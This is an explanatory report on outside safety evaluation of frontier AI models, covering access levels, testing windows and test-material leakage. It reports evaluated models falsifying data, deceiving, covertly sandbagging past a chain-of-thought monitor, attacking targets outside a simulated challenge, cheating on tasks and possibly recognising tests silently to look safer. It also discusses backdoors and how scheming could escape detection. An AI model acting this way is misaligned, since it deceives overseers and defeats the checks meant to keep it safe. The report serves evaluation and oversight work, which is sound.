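Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on new examples. An evaluator with permission to fine-tune a model can find out whether a poor score reflects its real ability. A model that was hiding an ability, or was unfamiliar with the test's format, may improve sharply after a few dozen examples, and Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. Fine-tuning can also produce false alarms. If the evaluator trains the model on thousands of expert-written laboratory protocols and it then writes good protocols, the evaluator may only have shown that the model learns quickly. Fine-tuning is most relevant when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends it for that case.

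The deepest level of access is to the model's internals. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and *gradients* show how its output would change if its internal values changed. Researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, on the activations to look for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance, or can alter the activations directly and see how the model behaves. Access to internals matters most for finding a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the model meets some trigger. An evaluator that doesn't know the trigger could question the model at length without finding the backdoor. Probes can still give false alarms, for example by reacting to text *about* lying when the model is honest.

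Access to a developer's documents lets an evaluator check the evidence behind a safety claim instead of accepting the claim on trust. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR drew on a version containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. It also used a draft of Anthropic's internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Documents help with model tests too. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, may show that the model avoided a subject because the developer told it to. Knowing which topics the developer filtered out of the training data helps an evaluator decide what to probe.

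A review based only on documents supports a weaker conclusion. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. They called the review relatively lightweight. A reviewer in that position can catch bad reasoning, but catching a false or missing fact is much harder because the company wrote the only evidence the reviewer has.

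### The three Access Levels

Evaluators and developers have had no common vocabulary for describing access, so "we gave outside experts access" could mean nearly anything. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, and for each they set out what access to the model, what information about it and how much time evaluators should get. "Black-box" access means sending requests to the model and reading its responses, "grey-box" access adds a partial view of its internals, and "white-box" access gives full access to them.

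| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities, classifier responses | AL2 plus all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to classifiers |
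| Information | System prompt, tools, training topics, statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | AL1 plus detailed testing methods and deployment settings | AL2 plus breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, classifier thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

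Charnock and colleagues expect more access to reduce both false negatives, where an evaluation misses a real danger, and false positives, where it reports one that doesn't exist. They think evaluators with AL1 access will probably find only the obvious vulnerabilities. With AL2 access, evaluators should find more of the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model, and get steadier estimates by using log-probabilities. With AL3 access, they should find dangers that questioning the model would never reveal. The paper also argues that more time and information can reduce false positives, because evaluators can repeat a test that gives a surprising result and understand its context before they report it.

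These arguments come from earlier research. Nobody has tested them directly by giving three teams the same model at three levels of access and counting their mistakes. The evidence is stronger that deeper access reduces missed dangers, because researchers examining the internals of openly available models have found harmful behaviour that they missed when they only questioned the models. There is less evidence that it reduces false alarms. AL2 and AL3 also allow fine-tuning and probes, which can cause false alarms themselves, so an evaluator that uses them carelessly could end up with more false alarms or fewer.

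Recent evaluations meet these levels unevenly. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol covered most of what AL1 asks for on the model side, but even well-equipped evaluators get less time than AL1 asks for. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the AL1 minimum, and Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. Charnock and colleagues say that a developer need not offer the same level on every dimension, so readers will learn more from a report that describes model access, information and time separately than from one that gives only a single label such as "AL1".

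Generous terms in one area also can't fully make up for restrictive terms in another. An evaluator with only a week has no time to read a thousand pages of internal test results, and an evaluator with full documentation still won't find a backdoor by asking questions. But log-probabilities reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs for a precise estimate, so a developer in a hurry could offer them in partial exchange for a shorter testing window.

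### Why developers hold back

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and to protect training data and model weights especially. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model without paying to train it and without its safeguards. The Forum also expects assessors to prove that they can handle privileged access securely before they get it. It warns that thoroughly replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. In its view, outside assessment can complement internal safety work but can't replace it.

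Theft of weights is the most serious of these worries, but also the easiest to address for most kinds of access. When an evaluator uses an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can also keep the weights during much grey-box and white-box work, by running the evaluator's analysis and returning only the results, or by having the evaluator work at its offices. The deepest access still carries some risk. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that someone with enough detail about a model's outputs or gradients can reconstruct parts of it. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where an evaluator can run tests without either side revealing confidential information, may eventually help, but they are still cumbersome.

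Trade secrets are harder to protect, because people remember what they see. An evaluator that works for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design. The usual safeguards, all routine in other industries, are non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file and reading rooms on the developer's premises. METR uses siloing and codenames for the same purpose. Charnock and colleagues think these measures are enough to put AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today, although they also say in the same paper that grey-box access brings "more significant security risks" than black-box access. The two statements are compatible if the evaluators are few and vetted and their access is closely logged, but they would be hard to reconcile for a programme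 open to any qualified researcher.

Attackers have targeted evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A developer could fairly cite these incidents as a reason for caution, but they are also a reason to help evaluators pay for better security. A small non-profit needs much the same defences as a large firm but has far fewer people to build them, so the Forum's demand for "security readiness" favours large evaluators, whether or not they are the best testers.

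Some of what developers want to keep secret is merely embarrassing. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a critical blog post from 2024, lists demonstrations of models misbehaving among the things that might leak, along with product features and release dates. A leaked release date helps competitors and tells the public little about safety, whereas evidence of misbehavior is what the evaluator is looking for. An agreement that treats both as confidential gives the developer protection it has no security reason to want, so an evaluator would do well to negotiate separate terms for each.

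Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. Employees have to keep a separate version of the model running for the evaluator while the company's engineers rebuild the systems it runs on, and they have to answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one liaison and following a shared standard, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each new evaluation from scratch. Most of the work of setting up accounts and access controls also happens during the first evaluation, and later ones can reuse it.

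Release dates cause the sharpest conflict, because every extra week of testing may be a week of lost sales. A long testing window also creates a technical problem, because the model may change so much during twenty business days that the results apply to a version nobody will use. One answer is to stop tying evaluations to releases. In its pilot, METR examined what each company was running internally during a fixed month, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. This removes the pressure of a launch date and covers risks that arise before any launch. But it can't show customers whether a particular released model is safe, so it can only supplement pre-deployment tests.

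### Who gets in

In 2024, few outside evaluators got access to models before release. The post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found only one recent case, in which Google DeepMind shared a model with the British institute, and it judged that sharing minimal. METR's list of its own evaluations is consistent with this, with no entries between a joint one for GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and one for GPT-4o in August 2024.

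METR lists eleven evaluations done in partnership with a developer between August 2024 and September 2026, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Partnership doesn't always mean early access, since OpenAI had released GPT-4o about three months before METR's report on it. Even so, the 2024 criticism no longer applies to the leading American companies. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In October 2026 Anthropic said it was working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models.

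The agreement with Goodfire may also widen the access outsiders get. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire's researchers are to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, though Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The same few evaluators appear repeatedly, as they did in the study of 75 system cards. Expertise explains part of this. Previous access also helps, because an evaluator that has handled one unreleased model can show the next developer that it is secure and discreet, while a newcomer has no way to build such a record. A university group with better tests but no security staff would probably lose out to an established evaluator with worse tests.

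System cards name the evaluators that received access, but neither they nor METR's list shows who asked and was refused. A missing name is only weak evidence of a refusal. For example, xAI has given METR access and free tokens but isn't among the companies that METR names as partners in risk assessment. xAI may have refused, or METR may never have asked. Every system card could state how many evaluators requested access and how many received it, which would settle such questions with little effort and without naming anyone.

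### Testing without an agreement

Researchers whom a developer ignores can still test its model once it is public, but doing so may break the developer's rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that researchers reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none comprehensively protected outside safety research. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this research, so anyone who bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for national security threats risked a ban and possibly a lawsuit. Companies had also suspended researchers who reported flaws. These findings date from February 2025, and individual companies may have changed their terms since.

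As a remedy, the researchers propose a *safe harbour*, a promise by the developer not to ban or sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules. Many software companies already make such promises to people who look for flaws in ordinary software. That field also has settled customs for reporting a flaw before publishing it, and the US Department of Justice provides legal safeguards. AI safety research had no equivalent, even though several AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

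Developers reasonably object that a criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon would claim to be a researcher. Rules can address much of this problem, for instance by requiring researchers to report their findings privately first and to keep dangerous material to themselves. The problem arises less often with models whose weights can be downloaded, because a researcher can run a copy without an account that the developer could suspend.

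A safe harbour would strengthen evaluators' position in negotiating early access, although it wouldn't itself give them a model before its release, a helpful-only version or internal documents. An evaluator that a developer had turned away could start work on the day of release and publish within weeks, without fear of losing its account. A developer deciding whether to grant early access would then have to consider that refusing could mean learning about a flaw when its customers did, instead of privately and while there was still time to fix it.

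## What can be concluded from a few days of testing

An evaluator has to do more than run tests during its testing window. Staff first connect their software to the developer's API and check that the model can use its tools. They then look for the prompts and settings that produce its best performance, run the tests, read the transcripts, rerun whatever went wrong and write up the results. The developer's review also takes time. According to miclchen, METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it had ten days between the first checkpoint and its preliminary findings.

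Some of this work, such as setup and writing, takes about as long in a short window as in a long one. If each takes a day, a developer that cuts the window from ten days to three (70%) cuts testing time from eight days to one (almost 90%).

Reading transcripts can greatly change a result. METR (2026) got widely differing time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs, depending on how it treated those in which the model had cheated. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats. Checking this would require rewording the tasks and running them again. Mistakes in setting up a test can also make reruns necessary. Nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. An outside evaluator that finds such a mistake after losing access cannot rerun the test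 until the public version is released.

Scoring rules also need checking. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, written after the card came out, a stricter definition of deception cut GPT-5's rate in one test environment from 57% to 2.1%. Apollo had also reported that GPT-5 deceived less often when it showed awareness of being tested, and took this as a sign that the awareness caused the good behavior. It withdrew the claim after a better analysis showed that differences between the environments explained the pattern. Apollo doesn't blame a lack of time for either error, but both corrections came from rechecking, which is hard to fit into a few days.

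When time is short, long agent tasks are among the first tests evaluators drop. The British AI Security Institute examined whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It completed four tests that did not require the model to act as an agent, but not the agentic ones, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Evaluators tend to drop experiments that would explain a surprising result next, because they can't design them until they have the result. They keep ready-made tests because a computer can run them thousands of times overnight. A report from a short testing period may therefore have very large samples from old tests and little that the evaluator designed for the new model.

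### How long evaluators have had

The table lists testing windows that developers or evaluators have disclosed. The entries up to April 2026 come from miclchen, who had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research and then spot-checked and corrected it. The two later entries come from METR and OpenAI.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
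| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days, 2 with visible chain of thought |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming |
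| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
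| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | External testing groups | "a number of weeks" |

Testing windows have not clearly grown longer. The European Union's Code of Practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks, and the AI Evaluator Forum's standard says that substantially new systems often need that long. Of the cases from 2025 and 2026, only GPT-5's testing window could have met that norm. METR got its first checkpoint four weeks before the release, though its evaluation took three weeks.

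Some of these figures also overstate the working time available because they count calendar days. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included the Easter weekend and only six weekdays. The table omits evaluations of undisclosed length, such as METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and models that an evaluator never received. The British institute, for example, had no pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

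### Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six environments built to show whether a model would deceive people or sabotage work. The falsified data labels came from one of these, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Although Sol had far fewer runs, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.1% to 0.3% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol.

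Apollo also did 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Astra falsified nothing in these, although at the earlier rate it would have produced about 34 cases. This suggests that the falsifications depended on what the prompt said about consequences rather than being random slips. But the control prompt may also have looked more like a test of honesty. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

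At the "xhigh" setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead. Its data therefore can't show how much of the fall from 36% to 0.17% was accompanied by a rise in awareness. Because of this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence.

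Ten thousand runs gave Apollo plenty of data on this task. The result is evidence against Astra being a model that falsifies data as readily as Sol did and is poor at recognising tests. But Apollo had no way to tell whether Astra was honest or was dishonest and good at recognising tests.

Ten weeks earlier, METR had described how such a result might come about. It found Sol's open cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported them and would presumably catch worse behaviour too. It said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults of this kind, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra did show far fewer. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, also misbehaved much less often than its predecessors. Apollo Research had less confidence in that improvement because Argon voiced awareness of being tested much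 more often, in one case writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

OpenAI had evidence on this question that Apollo lacked. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had both models continue them in simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%, but when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Tasks taken from real work are harder to recognise as tests, so this is better evidence of improvement than the falsification result. But outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of the results, and the comparison doesn't measure awareness that a model doesn't voice.

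### Why Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo faced a similar problem in January 2026 and chose not to give an assessment. Anthropic gave it an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs frequently indicated awareness of being evaluated. Apollo judged that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, and that these would take significant time to develop. According to the summary Apollo co-wrote for the system card, the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo has also indicated that it had less testing time than the twelve days between the first checkpoint and the release, according to miclchen.

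When an evaluator declines, the public learns less, but no one can quote "no egregious misalignment" as proof that the model is safe. With Astra, Apollo published figures and a warning, which is more useful to researchers, but people can easily repeat the figures without the warning.

The British institute reported on Opus 4.6 after three working days. It tested whether the model would sabotage safety research and found no case of it. It also found that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at spotting tests but mentioned them less often, which is a reason to be careful with the sabotage result. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When shown two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the older model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who describe the institute's methods,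 treat the ability to tell tests from deployment as something to measure alongside sabotage.

Apollo found "high levels" of voiced awareness and the institute found 2.3%, but they used different tests, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. Apollo's work on GPT-5 had already shown that awareness varies greatly between environments.

### How much silent recognition could hide

A calculation shows how much unvoiced awareness could distort the Astra result. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, the observed rate of misbehaviour is the real rate multiplied by the share of tests the model fails to recognise. The real rate would then be 0.17% divided by that share.

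| Share of tests recognised | Real rate implied by an observed 0.17% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17% |
| 41.1% | 0.29% |
| 50.6% | 0.34% |
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 96.6% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 34% |

If Astra recognised only the tests it said it recognised, its real falsification rate would be about 0.3%, and its awareness of being tested would hardly matter. If it recognised 96.6% of the tests without saying so, the same observation would fit a real rate of 5%. Astra would have to recognise about 99.5% of tests to be as prone to falsification as Sol appeared to be.

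Evidence on silent recognition is thin, and some of it comes from other models. Opus 4.6 scored 80% when choosing between two conversations, which is the score it would get if it recognised the test in 60% of pairs and guessed in the rest. For Astra, 60% recognition would imply a real rate of only about 0.4%. But Astra is a later model, and Apollo's environments may be easier to spot than the institute's. Astra can also do more thinking than Sol without writing it down. The institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, though it warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

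The assumption that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test does not hold for at least one model, GPT-5, which sometimes deceived even while reasoning that it was in an alignment test. Apollo Research found such reasoning in 14.4% of all samples and 7.2% of the deceptive ones. For a model like that, the real rate would be closer to the observed rate than the table implies.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In another of the British institute's tests, Astra worked on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which it appeared to have internet access. It attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. If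 it attacked only because it knew the environment was simulated, the 12% rate would overstate the danger. The institute was still running experiments on this when it reported. It noted that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before causing real security incidents.

### What more time would fix

With several more weeks, the British institute could probably have finished its agentic tests of Astra, and Apollo could have studied how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Apollo had proposed two ways to do this after its work on GPT-5. One is to compare results from versions of the same test that differ in how obviously they are tests. The other is to edit the model's reasoning, inserting or removing the thought that it is being tested. Even without a longer window, evaluators can build some of these tests between releases,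 using public models for practice, though a new model may recognise tests that older ones did not.

More testing time alone won't show evaluators whether a model has recognised that it is being tested if the model doesn't write this down. Anthropic found high rates of this unvoiced awareness in Opus 4.6 through studies that included examining the model's internal activity. Outside evaluators who see only text can't repeat such studies, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give them deeper access.

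Extra days of testing with a visible chain of thought may also be less useful than before. OpenAI instructed its models to answer questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra. The test measured what Astra could do when instructed, and OpenAI found much less evidence that Astra hides its reasoning unprompted.

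Developers also need to make sure that models aren't simply getting better at evading the systems that monitor them. METR calls this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Extending API access from a week to a month would not help.

### What the final checkpoint can miss

Most outside evaluators test a final or nearly final checkpoint, assuming that any problem with the model will still be visible there. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) disputes this assumption for scheming. It argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. A half-trained model may not yet meet both conditions. For example, it might write openly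 about deceiving its trainers and later learn to leave such thoughts out. An evaluator that saw only the finished model would then find nothing.

Some related changes during training are well documented. Apollo Research compared an early and a late checkpoint from an experimental OpenAI training run that included no safety training, and found more voiced evaluation awareness in the late one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a rise from 2% to over 20% during capability training of OpenAI's o3. In these cases a trait became more visible, whereas Apollo worries about a trait that becomes visible and then disappears. Apollo says that nobody has yet seen a real schemer emerge. It thinks scheming is likely to be easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this. It also intends to offer assessments of training runs, so it has an interest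 in the conclusion.

A second argument applies even if models don't scheme. When developers see bad behaviour during training, they fix it, sometimes by adding examples of better behaviour. Each fix may be reasonable, but many of them together make the warning signs less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts. The danger is greatest when the warning sign is the chain of thought. If a developer responds to alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking reasoning, the next model may write nicer reasoning without behaving any better. The final checkpoint doesn't show how often this happened, so Apollo wants developers to log such decisions and share the log with outside reviewers.

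Apollo suggests starting with tests that the evaluator writes and the developer runs on intermediate checkpoints. Direct access would be better because the evaluator could follow up on its findings, but having the developer run the tests exposes less of the developer's work. Either way, the evaluator can work while training continues, so these tests needn't delay a release. They would complement tests of the final checkpoint, which is still closest to what the public will use.

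### Choosing the length and timing

Charnock and colleagues compare fixed, flexible and continuous periods for assessments inside a company, but much of the comparison applies to API testing too. A fixed period lets both sides plan staff and costs, which makes a developer more likely to agree to it. However, the evaluator must choose the length before it knows the system. As the deadline approaches, the evaluator also has a reason to ignore an odd result that would take days to explain.

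A flexible period ends when the evaluator has met agreed criteria, such as finishing a list of tests or answering each question to a stated level of confidence. Without a maximum length it could last too long, and the two sides may disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. Still, even a little flexibility can help. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site for their investigation at OpenAI but ended up with six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report.

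Continuous access, which Anthropic has promised to an embedded team, leaves no gaps between reviews and lets evaluators check whether a fix still works months later. It is also the most expensive option and brings evaluators close to the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues think the pace of AI progress already justifies continuous access. Where it isn't feasible, they recommend flexible reviews on a regular schedule, with extra ones after important events.

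Timing affects how far a developer can influence the result. A developer that decides case by case when to invite an evaluator can choose times when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare. Tests triggered by events, such as a jump in capability or a serious incident, focus effort where the risk has changed. However, many such events are visible only inside the company, so the evaluator depends on the developer to report them.

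Unannounced inspections are routine in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards, but they are harder to carry out at an AI company, which has to vet visitors and arrange their access. They would also add little to a test of a fixed checkpoint, because the developer can't improve it at short notice. They are more useful for checking whether the company's staff follow its safety rules on an ordinary day.

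A fixed minimum period with a right to extend would combine some of these advantages for a test before release. A contract might guarantee fifteen working days and allow ten more if the evaluator finds high evaluation awareness, a fault in the test software or a result it can't explain. The developer would know the latest end date from the start, and the evaluator could follow up an unexpected finding without having to ask the developer for more time.

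## Keeping test material secret from the developer

An evaluator that tests a model through an API sends every question to the developer's servers, where the model runs. If it wants to ask the next model the same questions, it has to trust that nobody kept or used them in the meantime. A longer testing window makes this problem worse, because the evaluator sends more of its material.

### How a test leaks

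When an evaluator sends questions about dangerous viruses to a developer's servers, software there may scan them before they reach the model. The newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) that classifiers checked every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering.

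The servers may then save the questions. By default, OpenAI logs prompts and answers to watch for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. People may also read the saved questions. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't read retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems have flagged. A tamper-proof log records each time they do.

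Once the developer has the questions on file or its staff remember them, engineers might add them to the next model's training data, write similar ones to train on, or adjust the filters to block them.

Under such rules, the developer is most likely to keep and read tests of dangerous abilities, which are the ones evaluators most want to protect. Automated systems are likely to flag a question about making a virus spread more easily because it looks like misuse, and Anthropic's automatic deletion after 30 days doesn't apply to flagged content. Anthropic can keep that content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, also in The Batch. These rules apply to ordinary customers. Evaluators may negotiate better ones, but their contracts are rarely public.

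An evaluator that tests a model's safeguards usually wants the developer to learn which attacks worked. If 40 of 300 attacks succeed, the developer should hear about those 40 so that it can block them. Reusing them afterwards shows only whether the developer fixed known weaknesses, and reveals little about how the model would withstand an attacker with new ideas. The evaluator should therefore budget for writing new attacks for each test.

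### What a promise of zero retention covers

Since March 2023 OpenAI has promised not to train on data sent through its API unless the customer agrees, but it still has a copy of that data. Under *zero data retention*, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

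Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and it doesn't cover everything. OpenAI still stores content sent through some features, including file uploads, large batches of requests and fine-tuning jobs. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on expert answers to find out whether it is hiding an ability, those answers stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them. Temporary caches can last up to 24 hours. After notifying a customer, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

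In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days on its Mythos and Fable models. It explained that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under those terms. Anthropic has since given some customers a temporary zero-retention option for the Fable models, which its *Covered Models* says is for their own internal business applications. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but doesn't state the data terms under which the foundation got those scores.

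An evaluator can hardly check that a developer is keeping such a promise. Copying a question leaves no mark on it, so the evaluator would have to search the developer's logs, backups and monitoring tools, and be sure it had found them all. It could instead put an invented fact, such as a discovery by a made-up chemist, into a question that it sends only to that developer. If a later model reproduced the fact, the question must have leaked, but a model's failure to reproduce it would show very little, because models often don't memorise text that appears only once in their training data.

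A court can also override a developer's usual deletion schedule. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI made the company keep chat logs that it would otherwise have erased, as The Batch noted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its zero-retention customers because it had never held their data. A real zero-retention arrangement is therefore worth having, even though the evaluator has to trust the developer to honor it.

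### Deliberate training, accidents and tuning

A developer can train on a test deliberately, by putting the questions or close copies of them into the training data. It can also do so by accident, for instance if somebody posts the questions on a website and a program that collects training text picks them up unnoticed. A developer that knows an evaluator's method can also tune a model to it without seeing the questions. If it knows that the evaluator uses simulated offices in which an AI agent finds incriminating emails, it can build many similar offices and train the model in them.

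These differ greatly in how much the developer is to blame, but the score looks the same in each case. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which they couldn't tell what had happened. An ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The model receives the grids as numbers from 0 to 9. People see the numbers as colours, and by convention 3 is green and 6 is magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, although the testers' instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

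The model had evidently seen plenty of ARC material, but this doesn't show that the secret tasks leaked, since the public ones use the same colours. Chollet and colleagues think the public and secret tasks are so alike that a model trained heavily on the public ones gets an advantage on both. They say this is happening "accidentally or intentionally", and that they can't measure how much it helps.

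Results on the next version of the test raised a similar suspicion. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, about two weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, pointed out that Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format became public and might have trained on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Tuning to the ARC-AGI-3 format could explain this result, but so could a difference in the skills the two sets of puzzles require.

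Developers have an obvious reason to want high scores on ARC-AGI, which measures ability. They have a better excuse for training against safety tests, because they are supposed to remove bad behaviour when they find it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) mentions that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into evaluations, which are then "subject to hill climbing", meaning that the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to improve its score. This is normal engineering when the tests belong to the developer. If an outside evaluator's scenarios were added to these evaluations, Goodhart's law would apply to them too, and the evaluator might mistake the better score for independent confirmation that the developer's training had worked.

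### The mutual privacy problem

Developers and evaluators each have secrets to protect from the other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the *mutual privacy problem*. They argue that work on outside access has concentrated on the developer's secrets, with little attention to the evaluator's.

They define the problem with sets. M stands for the model's owner, which is the developer, and E for the evaluator.

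- I_M is all the information M has, and I_E is all the information E has. "Information" here includes models, datasets and knowledge of what the other side is doing.
- P_M is the part of I_M that M wants to keep from E. P_E is the part of I_E that E wants to keep from M.
- R_E is the part of I_M that E requires for the evaluation. R_M is the part of I_E that M requires.

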